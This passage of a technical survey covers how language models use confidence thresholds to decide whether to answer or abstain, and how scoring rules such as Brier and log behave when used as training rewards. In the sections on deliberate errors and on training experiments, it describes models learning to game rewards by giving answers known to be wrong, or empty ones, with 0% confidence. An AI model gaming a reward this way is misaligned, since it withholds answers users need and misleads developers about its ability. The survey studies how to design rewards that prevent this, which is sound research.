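A model might fail to apply the threshold because it lacks an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. To test this, Moon supplied the probability. Each prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer and a statement that this answer had, for example, a 70% chance of being correct. The model then had to give the answer or abstain under the rule. Moon used 50 questions and seven probabilities from 20% to 95%.

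For probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%, a model that follows the rule gives the answer at t = 0.5 and abstains at t = 0.9. For the other three probabilities, it makes the same choice at both thresholds. Moon measured how much the chance of giving the answer fell from t = 0.5 to t = 0.9 in the first group, then subtracted the fall in the second group. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

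This measure is somewhat harsh, because a model that switches at the right point scores well below 1 if it switches gradually. Moon calculates a score of 0.22 for one such model and 0.05 for another that switches even more gradually. But the switching points were also wrong. The final OLMo 3 was equally likely to answer and abstain when the supplied probability was 55% at t = 0.5, 64% at t = 0.75 and 68% at t = 0.9. Its switching point rose by only 13 percentage points between the lowest and highest thresholds, when it should have risen by 40.

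Tulu 3's and SmolLM3's choices depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the supplied number, so the test doesn't isolate their use of the threshold. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the supplied number, so its result is better evidence of a failure to apply the rule. When Moon removed the question and answer and posed the choice in the abstract, the average rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints scored 0.30 to 0.51. Some models can apparently do the comparison but don't do it when given an actual answer.

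The same gap appeared in two 14-billion-parameter models. On a smaller set of 20 questions, with their own answers shown, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31. But when they answered questions in the ordinary way with the extra line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively.

### What larger models do with stated stakes

Larger models respond more to thresholds, though not in the proportions the rule requires. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice with four options. They told each model to rate its confidence privately, then answer if it was above a threshold and otherwise choose a fifth option, which was to ask an all-knowing model for advice. They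 varied the threshold from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points.

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. The researchers had measured each model's confidence beforehand from the probabilities it gave the options, so they could fit a formula to its decisions. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer and abstain was roughly

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6, with both in percent.

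A model that follows the rule would switch from abstaining to answering when its confidence reached the threshold. Solving the formula for confidence shows that GPT-4o was more cautious. It needed about 60% confidence to be as likely to answer as to abstain when the threshold was only 10%, and about 82% when it was 50%. At a threshold of 90% it would have needed more than 100%, so it was more likely to abstain than answer even when certain. The offer of expert advice may have encouraged this caution by making abstaining more attractive than a plain "I don't know" would have been.

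The prompt written for GPT-4o barely worked on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma always abstain at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's response to the threshold is therefore partly a result of choosing a prompt that produced it.

In a separate test, the same researchers changed Gemma's confidence directly. They averaged its internal activations over 25 correct answers given with high confidence and over 25 given with low confidence, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding or subtracting this difference while Gemma worked on new questions varied its abstention rate from 7.0% to 66.5%, compared with 28.2% without intervention. About two thirds of the effect came from shifting confidence between the answers and the abstention option. Confidence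 therefore affects whether Gemma abstains, even if the model doesn't apply a stated threshold correctly.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded much less to stated stakes. They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The questions came from *Humanity's Last Exam*, the graduate-level science set GPQA Diamond and the school mathematics set GSM8K. Each model had to state its confidence and could abstain for zero points. Abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose.

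On *Humanity's Last Exam*, with penalties of 10 or more for a wrong answer, the models' decisions to answer or abstain matched their stated confidence on only 12% to 62% of questions. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51%. At that confidence, answering with a penalty of 10 has an expected score of 0.51 − 0.49 × 10 = −4.39, so the model should nearly always have abstained. Its decisions matched its stated confidence on 19% of questions.

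Wang and colleagues' prompt gave the models less help than an open rubric does. It stated the penalty but not the threshold, so a model had to work out that a penalty of 10 means abstaining below 91% confidence. It also asked for the model's "best answer", which may have discouraged abstaining. A second version, with instructions to use confidence to decide and to abstain if it was too low, made almost no difference. But that version still asked for a best answer, so the phrase may still have had an effect.

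*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) describes a similar experiment with multiple-choice questions. In two of the scoring schemes, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8 or 4. In the other two, a right answer earned 4 or 8 points and a wrong one lost 1. If refusing scores zero, the thresholds are 0.89, 0.80, 0.20 and 0.11 respectively. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so a model should never refuse at the two lowest thresholds. According to Moon's summary, frontier models refused more as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would maximise their score. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

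The oddest numbers come from Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, a study of prompts that combine a request for stated confidence, a payoff for each outcome and a short list of principles such as telling the truth. After each abstention, the researchers made the model guess anyway, which showed whether it had declined a question it would have got right. They also tried extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini with PopQA questions, leaving out the principles. The fourth column gives the probability of being correct above which answering has the better expected payoff:

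| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Break-even probability | Would-be errors declined | Would-be right answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 90% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.014 | 40% | 94% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 0.994 | 47% | 91% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | none | 78% | 68% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 should have made GPT-5 mini decline nearly everything, but its behaviour hardly changed. In the last row, abstaining earns 40 points and a right answer earns 1, so abstaining always scores higher. GPT-5 mini still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

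Zong and colleagues conclude that the reward for abstaining has far more influence than the penalty for errors. This seems to conflict with Moon's finding that raising t, the reward for abstaining in Kalai and colleagues' rubric, had little effect. Moon suggests that the two results are compatible if models respond more to whether abstaining earns a reward than to the size of that reward.

### Ways to obtain a confidence

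A proper scoring rule needs a probability, and the simplest way to get one is to ask the model. After the model had answered, Moon asked it in a second turn for a probability from 0 to 100. Kumaran and colleagues showed the model its earlier answer and had it choose among ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the range. Both methods work with any model that an evaluator can send messages to.

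Token probabilities are a second source of confidence estimates. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. With multiple-choice questions, the probability of the chosen option's number or letter can serve as the confidence. For free text, Zong and colleagues used the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Some companies don't provide access to these probabilities, so Zong and colleagues could do this for Llama 3 8B but not for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

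The evaluator can also show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read off the probability that the model gives to "True" instead of "False". Researchers call this probability P(True). For a variant called P(IK), short for "I know", the evaluator asks whether the model knows the answer before it has answered. Neither number is a probability of being correct until the evaluator has adjusted it using questions with known answers.

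The fourth method is repeated sampling, which Wei and colleagues used when they counted how often a model's most common answer came up. It needs only text replies, but it multiplies the compute required, and someone has to decide when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that a model that makes the same mistake every time will appear confident, so the method misses such errors. Even so, Kalai and colleagues' consistency check showed that agreement between samples carries useful information in strong models too.

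Moon measured how well three of these signals separate right answers from wrong ones. Instead of the number the model wrote, the stated-confidence row uses an average over all the numbers from 0 to 100 that it might have written, weighted by their token probabilities:

| Signal | Average AUROC over 12 checkpoints | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(True), after answering | 0.75 | 0.66 to 0.83 |
| P(IK), before answering | 0.73 | 0.68 to 0.77 |
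| Expected stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.83 |

All three are well above the 0.5 that random confidences would get, but far from 1. No method is best for every purpose. On Llama 3 8B, ranking answers by stated confidence worked better than ranking them by token probabilities for deciding which to decline, but the token probabilities had the better Brier score, 0.40 against 0.50.

The signals also contain different information. Kumaran and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between stated confidence and adjusted token probabilities, and each helped to predict abstention even when the other was already taken into account. A simple classifier using Gemma's internal activations from just before the model answered could predict both signals. An evaluator who collects only the stated confidence therefore probably misses some of what the model could report.

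### Stated confidence near the top of the scale

Models tend to state high confidence. In Moon's tests, the final OLMo 3 checkpoint gave 93% of its answers a confidence of 0.9 or above, and the final Tulu 3 checkpoint did so for 99%, although no checkpoint got more than 61% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. SmolLM3's confidences clustered lower. It stated exactly 0.75 for 32% to 75% of questions, depending on the checkpoint, so a threshold of 0.75 was the same as its most common stated confidence.

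When a model's written confidence numbers bunch together, they hide information contained in the probabilities it assigns to those numbers. Nearly all the numbers the final OLMo 3 wrote were 0.9 or above, so a threshold of 0.75 filters out almost none of its answers. Yet its expected stated confidence, the average of the possible numbers weighted by their probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.79.

How much damage this does depends on the questions. Wang and colleagues report these results for stated confidence, averaged over all penalties:

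| Model | GPQA: confidence | GPQA: calibration error | GPQA: Brier | HLE: confidence | HLE: calibration error | HLE: Brier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

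These models look well calibrated on GPQA because they were highly confident and mostly right. The questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) were much harder for them, but their confidence fell by only 6 to 17 points, and their calibration errors rose to around 0.5. Stating 50% for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.25, better than any of the ten models achieved on HLE. Good calibration on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on a harder one.

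Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from March 2026, is the newest model in these studies. In Zong and colleagues' tests on PopQA, its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.33 or 0.39, depending on the prompt. GPT-5 mini's error on the same questions was lower, at 0.10 or 0.17. None of the studies covers the models that led the AA-Omniscience ranking in late 2026, so the size of these errors in current frontier models is uncertain.

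Preference training is one source of overconfidence. Moon compared model checkpoints from before and after preference training on 500 multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the chosen option as the measure of confidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew in all four model families, by 0.093 on average, while accuracy hardly changed.

Preference training seems to have pushed probabilities towards the extremes without changing their order much. Dividing a model's raw scores by a single number, called a temperature, before converting them to probabilities can make the probabilities less extreme. After Moon chose the best temperature for each checkpoint, the calibration errors before and after preference training differed by at most 0.015. AUROC also changed by at most 0.016. A developer can therefore easily correct most of the added calibration error, but this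 requires access to the probabilities, which a user who sees only text doesn't have.

Models also improved on some measures related to uncertainty during preference training. The checkpoints' threshold scores under Kalai and colleagues' wording improved in all four families, and the AUROC of expected stated confidence rose in three, including from 0.57 to 0.76 in OLMo 3.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

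If a model has useful confidences but doesn't act on them, an evaluator can apply the threshold instead. Wang and colleagues did this using the models' stated confidence. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved every model's score by 0.31 to 0.69 points per question on the divided scale. But every score remained below zero, so never answering would still have been better. GPT-5-nano came closest, at −0.004, largely because its stated confidence was so low that the threshold removed most of its answers. On GPQA, averaged over all penalties, the gains were only 0.02 to 0.16, but nine of the ten models scored above zero.

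Moon used P(True), after adjusting it so that it matched how often answers with that value were right. This table compares the external threshold with the model's own decisions when it had the extra "I abstain" line. The scores are averages over the 12 checkpoints on the divided scale, and the last column is the score for giving every right answer and no wrong one:

| Threshold | Coverage: own decision | Coverage: external | Score: own decision | Score: external | Score: perfect selection |
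| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The external threshold was clearly better at 0.5. At 0.75 the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and at 0.9 both scored about the same as always abstaining.

Moon made the adjustment with graded answers from the same set of questions, which a real product wouldn't have. When Moon adjusted P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, the external threshold released 29% of the answers and scored −0.066, worse than both always abstaining and the models' own decisions. That score implies that only about half of the released answers were right, while the threshold required three quarters. When Moon adjusted on PopQA and applied the result to TriviaQA, the threshold was too strict. It released 11% of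 the answers at t = 0.75 and scored slightly above zero.

The adjustment changes how high P(True) must be for an answer to be accepted, but not how P(True) ranks the answers. The right cut-off differed between the two datasets, so an evaluator who reports calibrated confidence on one benchmark can have the same problem on another. The adjustment also requires a fair number of graded answers. For the final OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, the external threshold scored below zero when Moon used 100 graded training questions and above zero with 200. With unadjusted P(True), it scored −0.887 on the scale that penalizes errors.

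*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* replaces P(True) with a second copy of the model, trained to judge whether a proposed answer is right. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the trained judge distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than adjusted P(True) did. This raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, the trained judge also beat adjusted P(True) but still scored below always abstaining.

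### Training a model on the threshold

Moon also tried to teach the final OLMo 3 to follow the rule, by fine-tuning it on 2,276 TriviaQA questions with target replies. At t = 0.5 and t = 0.9, the target was an answer if adjusted P(True) was above the threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. A later version used four thresholds: 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table gives each version's coverage, with the external threshold for comparison:

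| Threshold | Trained at two thresholds | Trained at four thresholds | External threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The model trained at two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. Training at four thresholds fixed this, and the model scored higher than always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6, which it hadn't seen in training. It still failed a test that Moon had set beforehand, mainly because its decisions at a new threshold matched the external rule for a neighbouring threshold at least as well as the rule for the new one. At 0.75 its score was no better than always abstaining. Moon trained this version only once, and on more examples than the other, so the improvement may not be due to the extra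 thresholds alone.

The learned behavior was also easy to undo. Asking the model to reply in a few words raised coverage at t = 0.75 from 1% to about 94% for the first version and from 5% to 93% for the second.

Training OLMo 3 to state better confidences failed in a different way. In two of three runs, the model learned to state 29% confidence for about 99% of its answers. Both kinds of training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where Moon ran each once. At t = 0.75, the released model scored −0.054, the version trained on thresholds scored 0.088, and the version trained to state confidences scored 0.074 when the threshold was applied to its stated confidence. So Moon's failures on OLMo 3 don't show that training can't work. But Wu and colleagues found the same problem with reinforcement learning when they put the threshold in the prompt during training, and refusals didn't depend on it.

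### Reading a poor threshold score

A model can get a poor threshold score because it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or because it can tell them apart but doesn't use the threshold when deciding whether to answer. Two of Kumaran and colleagues' models illustrate the difference.

When the researchers lowered Gemma's confidence as far as they could, it declined two thirds of the questions and got 59% of the rest right. When they raised its confidence, it answered 93% of the questions and got 54% of those right, so declining most of the questions improved its accuracy by about five points. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.62, which means no threshold rule based on them would have helped much.

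On a separate set of similar questions, GPT-4o's token probabilities distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. When it could abstain, without a stated threshold, it answered 43% of the questions and got 69% of those right, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. If the AUROC was the same on these questions, keeping the 43% of forced answers with the highest token probabilities would have given an accuracy of at least 81%. The token probabilities were therefore a much better guide to GPT-4o's errors than its decisions to abstain were. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.

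Moon's external threshold roughly separates the two causes. With the extra line at t = 0.5, the checkpoints' own decisions scored 0.212 below perfect selection, and the external threshold recovered 0.067 of that, about a third. At t = 0.75 it recovered only 0.004 of 0.111, so applying the rule correctly would have gained almost nothing, because P(True) picked out too few answers that were reliable enough. Most of the gain at this threshold had already come from the extra line. Without it, the checkpoints averaged about −0.17 on the full set of questions.

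This division probably understates what the models don't know about themselves. The external threshold used graded answers to convert P(True) into probabilities, so part of its gain came from the evaluator's information. Moon also compared the models' decisions with choosing by P(True) when both answered the same number of questions. With the extra line, choosing by P(True) made no clear difference to accuracy, so the gain at t = 0.5 came mostly from answering more questions rather than choosing better ones.

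Thresholding afterwards can also make a model look more ignorant than it is, if the evaluator uses a poor measure of confidence. Zong and colleagues compared models' own decisions under their full prompt with a cut-off on stated confidence, again at equal coverage. They subtracted the share of would-be right answers that the model declined from the share of would-be errors that it declined:

| Model | Own decision | Cut-off on stated confidence |
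| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.28 |

Gemini's and Llama's decisions to abstain were a better guide to their errors than their stated confidence was. Judging Llama by its stated confidence alone would have underestimated how well it can recognise its own errors. Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% over the best alternative, but most of that comes from Llama, and GPT-5 mini got slightly worse.

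If applying a threshold to the model's confidence afterwards raises the score substantially, the confidence contained information that the model didn't use when deciding whether to answer. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the information or the evaluator may have asked for it in the wrong way. Trying a second measure of confidence, such as P(True) alongside the stated number, helps to tell which is the case.

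Moon recommends that evaluations with a stated threshold report three quantities: how often the model abstains, whether its decisions respond consistently to the threshold, and how its choice of questions to answer compares with a confidence measure's choice at equal coverage. Moon also asks evaluators to say how they count abstentions, because some of these comparisons changed when a different grader did the counting. A high abstention rate alone does not show that a model is following the threshold. With the extra line, the final OLMo 3 declined 98% of questions at t = 0.9, but it also declined 97% at t = 0.5.

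## What training on each score produces

Developers can use these scores to train models as well as test them. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many replies, a program gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely, even when they involve behaviour that the designer of the score never wanted. Under the Brier score, for example, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence in it.

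### Deliberate errors

The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper assumes the answer is fixed and finds the best confidence to state with it. A language model also chooses the answer, so it can lower its expected penalty by choosing one that is certain to be wrong. Suppose its best guess at the year a bridge opened has a 0.3 chance of being right. If it gives that year with 30% confidence, its expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it gives a year in the distant future with 0% confidence, its penalty is zero. The deliberate error scores better for any best guess whose chance of being right is strictly between 0 and 1. Even at 0.9, the best guess has an expected penalty of 0.09.

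Both objections that Kalai and colleagues raise to the calibration error in *Humanity's Last Exam* also apply to the Brier score when it is used alone. A model that always states 0% gets a perfect score if all its answers are wrong and the worst possible score if they are all right.

The second case matters less for training, because the model that is always right could improve its score by raising its confidence. The model that is always wrong already has a perfect score, so training would not push it to change.

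A threshold score closes the loophole because only right answers score above zero. Abstaining scores zero, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), which is zero or less. Applying the threshold afterwards also closes the loophole, because the evaluator counts an answer with 0% confidence as an abstention.

### Adding a reward for correctness

The Brier score needs only a small repair, which is to add one point for a right answer. The reward is then 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. If the model states its true probability, the expected reward is

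p − p(1 − p) = p².

For the bridge, that is 0.09. A deliberate error with 0% confidence still earns zero, so the honest guess is now better. The same holds for any p above zero. (This reward is twice the average threshold score over evenly spread thresholds, so it isn't surprising that it closes the loophole too.)

The same repair doesn't work for the log score. At p = 0.3 the expected reward is

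0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ −0.31,

which is worse than the zero for a deliberate error. This table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt under four rewards. A deliberate error with 0% confidence earns zero under all of them.

| p | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + twice Brier | Correctness + log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
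| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Tan and colleagues calculate that when the reward is correctness plus the log score, a deliberately wrong answer is the better choice when p is below about 0.65. If twice the Brier score replaces the log score, the break-even point is 0.5.

The expected reward in the log column is lowest at p ≈ 0.27. Below that point, a slightly better answer lowers the expected reward. Between 0.27 and 0.65, a slightly better answer raises it, but a deliberate error would earn even more. Training changes a model gradually, so a model that starts in this range may keep improving its answers and never learn to make deliberate errors.

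Correctness plus Brier gives little reward for improving on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.1 under accuracy alone.

### Which rewards are safe

Damani and colleagues proved that the correctness-plus-Brier reward has two properties a developer wants. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is correct. Among answers with accurate confidences, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be correct.

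Their proof covers other scoring rules as well. Let the reward for a right answer be λ and subtract the penalty S(c, y) for the stated confidence. A model that states its true probability then has an expected reward of

W(p) = λp − p × S(p, 1) − (1 − p) × S(p, 0).

If the model finds a slightly better answer, p rises and so does the confidence it states. Because the rule is proper, a tiny change in confidence around its best value makes no difference to the expected penalty. That leaves

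W′(p) = λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

The bracket is the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one, both at stated confidence p. It is positive when p is low, because a right answer then makes the confidence look too low. The second property holds only if λ is at least as large as the bracket at every p.

For the Brier score, the bracketed term is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p. Its maximum is 1, so a reward of one point for a correct answer is just enough. For the log score, the term is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed reward is enough unless the developer sets a minimum confidence. With a minimum of 1%, the term never exceeds ln 99 ≈ 4.6, so a reward of 4.6 points is enough.

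Tan and colleagues generalised this result in 2026 to rewards in which the bonus for a right answer can vary with the stated confidence. Write f(c) for the reward for a right answer and g(c) for the reward for a wrong one. They call a reward "non-hackable" if it meets three requirements. A higher confidence should never lower the reward for a right answer or raise the reward for a wrong one. Stating the true probability should be the best choice. And a model that does so should never expect less from a more probable answer. They prove that a smooth reward meets all three exactly when:

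- f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are equal at every confidence c
- their common value is never positive
- as c approaches zero, f(c) is at least as large as g(c).

If the common value is negative everywhere, the true probability is the only best choice.

The first two conditions make the reward a proper scoring rule, and the third rules out deliberate errors. Under the Brier score alone, an answer with 0% confidence earns −1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the third condition fails. Adding one point for correctness raises the reward for the right answer to 0, and the condition just holds. Doubling the weight on the Brier score lowers that reward back to −1, and the condition fails again.

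Tan and colleagues also prove that the safe rewards are exactly the weighted averages of threshold scores, plus an offset. On the scale with a penalty for errors,

f(c) = f₀ + ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

g(c) = g₀ − ∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt,

where the weight w(t) is never negative and f₀ is at least as large as g₀. The offset consists of f₀, a fixed amount for every right answer, and g₀, a fixed amount for every wrong one.

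Setting w(t) = 2(1 − t) with no offset gives 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is correctness plus Brier. Setting w to zero, f₀ to 1 and g₀ to 0 gives ordinary accuracy. The Brier score alone uses the same weights as correctness plus Brier, but with f₀ = −1. It is therefore an average of threshold scores with one point subtracted for every right answer, which explains why a model can raise its score by making deliberate errors.

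For training, this result removes much of the disagreement between the two positions. A developer who wants both good answers and accurate confidences has to use a reward built from threshold scores, whether or not the model's input ever includes a threshold. But the theorems describe the best reply under each reward, and a trained model may not give that reply.

### Training models to state their confidence

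Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third came with both of the paragraphs needed to answer, a third with one and a third with neither. The model had to reason, answer, discuss what might be wrong with its answer and then state a confidence. These are the results on test questions that included both paragraphs:

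| Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness + Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Correctness + log | 59.5% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Brier alone | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | undefined |

Adding the Brier score reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. When the researchers took a model already trained for accuracy and trained it on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which earned a perfect Brier score but produced no right answers. When they applied the Brier reward only to the discussion and the confidence, not to the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53.

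The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. Averaged over six other question sets, the calibration error was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after training on correctness and 0.21 after training on correctness plus Brier. An average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still large. On HotpotQA, a developer could get most of the benefit without changing the answering model. A second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to judge the first one's answers, had a calibration error of 0.07. On the other question sets, its error was 0.24, and it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the model trained to state its own confidence, with an AUROC of 0.58 against 0.68.

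Damani and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models of similar size, though the effect was smaller for Qwen3-8B. On HotpotQA, the calibration error for OLMo 2 7B was 0.09, compared with 0.38 after training on correctness alone. For Qwen3-8B it was 0.23, compared with 0.36.

One experiment tested whether the log score's loophole matters in practice, using a toy task in which honest guesses are usually wrong. Five options have hidden probabilities, and the model sees between zero and five past draws and must predict the next one. It can also reply "−1" with 0% confidence if it is very unsure. Trained on correctness plus Brier, Qwen2.5-7B predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. Trained on correctness plus log, it replied "−1" almost every time, and its accuracy was 0%.

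The log reward did not do the same damage on HotpotQA, where accuracy was only a few points lower. But those test questions all came with the evidence needed to answer them. The incentive to make deliberate errors is strongest when that evidence is missing, so this test could miss some of the effect.

Tan and colleagues looked for this effect by splitting their results by difficulty. They trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on a variant of HotpotQA from which they had removed two paragraphs at random, some of them relevant. Their accuracy figures were:

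| Training reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone or log alone | about 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the weight on the Brier score reduced the number of right answers by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. This matches the theory, since a deliberate error increases the expected reward only when p is below 0.5. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Such a deliberate error doesn't mislead anyone, but it deprives the user of an answer that might have been right.

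The loophole's effect varied by dataset. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, correctness plus log and correctness plus twice Brier each reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty. On BigMath, correctness plus twice Brier left accuracy almost unchanged, even on hard problems where the model was right only about a third of the time and would have earned more reward by making deliberate errors. A scaled-down log reward, which is safe for confidences above about 0.5%, did no visible harm on any dataset.

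Training on safe rewards mostly matched the accuracy of training on correctness alone. The clear exception was on DeepMath, where the Brier-Log Hybrid (the safe reward made by averaging thresholds on the scale with a penalty for errors) got 33% of the easy problems right, compared with 53% for correctness alone. The theory doesn't explain this drop. Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B and a small version of Google's Gemma 4 on some of the datasets, with broadly similar results, so their evidence covers models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters.

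Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with correctness plus Brier. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Trained on correctness | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Trained on correctness + Brier | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.21 |

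The small model solved far fewer problems than GPT-5 but was much better at telling which of its solutions were right. Wu and colleagues then tested it on SimpleQA, without any training on factual questions. Its AUROC was 0.70, up from 0.56 before training, and its Brier score was 0.34, down from 0.76. They conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects. The model's ability to rank its answers did transfer to some extent, but its confidences were still much too high. It got only 5.8% of the questions right, so stating 6% confidence every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.05.

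### Training one model for each penalty

A developer who already knows the penalty for errors can train directly on the threshold score. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate model for each penalty. Their first experiment used Qwen3-1.7B and logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth.

The model trained with no penalty for wrong answers almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. The models trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 got fewer than 2% wrong. They abstained on about 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones, so they had learned to pick out the puzzles they were likely to get wrong.

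The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The last three columns below score each model per 100 problems at three different penalties:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty 0 | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
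| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

Each of these three models scored highest at the penalty it trained on. Across all five penalties, the model trained on a given penalty came first in only three cases. Training with a penalty of 1 looks like a good tradeoff here, as it removed nearly half the errors and lowered accuracy by one point.

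A developer with several models can also use them in sequence. Mohamadi and colleagues asked the most cautious model first and passed the question to the next model only if the previous one abstained. On MATH, this gave 90.0% right answers with an average of 1.58 calls per problem. Asking the penalty-free model 16 times and taking a majority vote gave 91.1%.

### Training one model for every threshold

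Keeping a separate model for each penalty is inconvenient, so several groups have tried to train one model that responds to a threshold stated in its prompt. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way, drawing a new threshold between 0 and 1 for each question and applying the matching penalty. When they tested the model on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the threshold barely affected how often it abstained. The model abstained too often even at a threshold of 0, where abstaining has no benefit, and still gave wrong answers at a threshold of 1.

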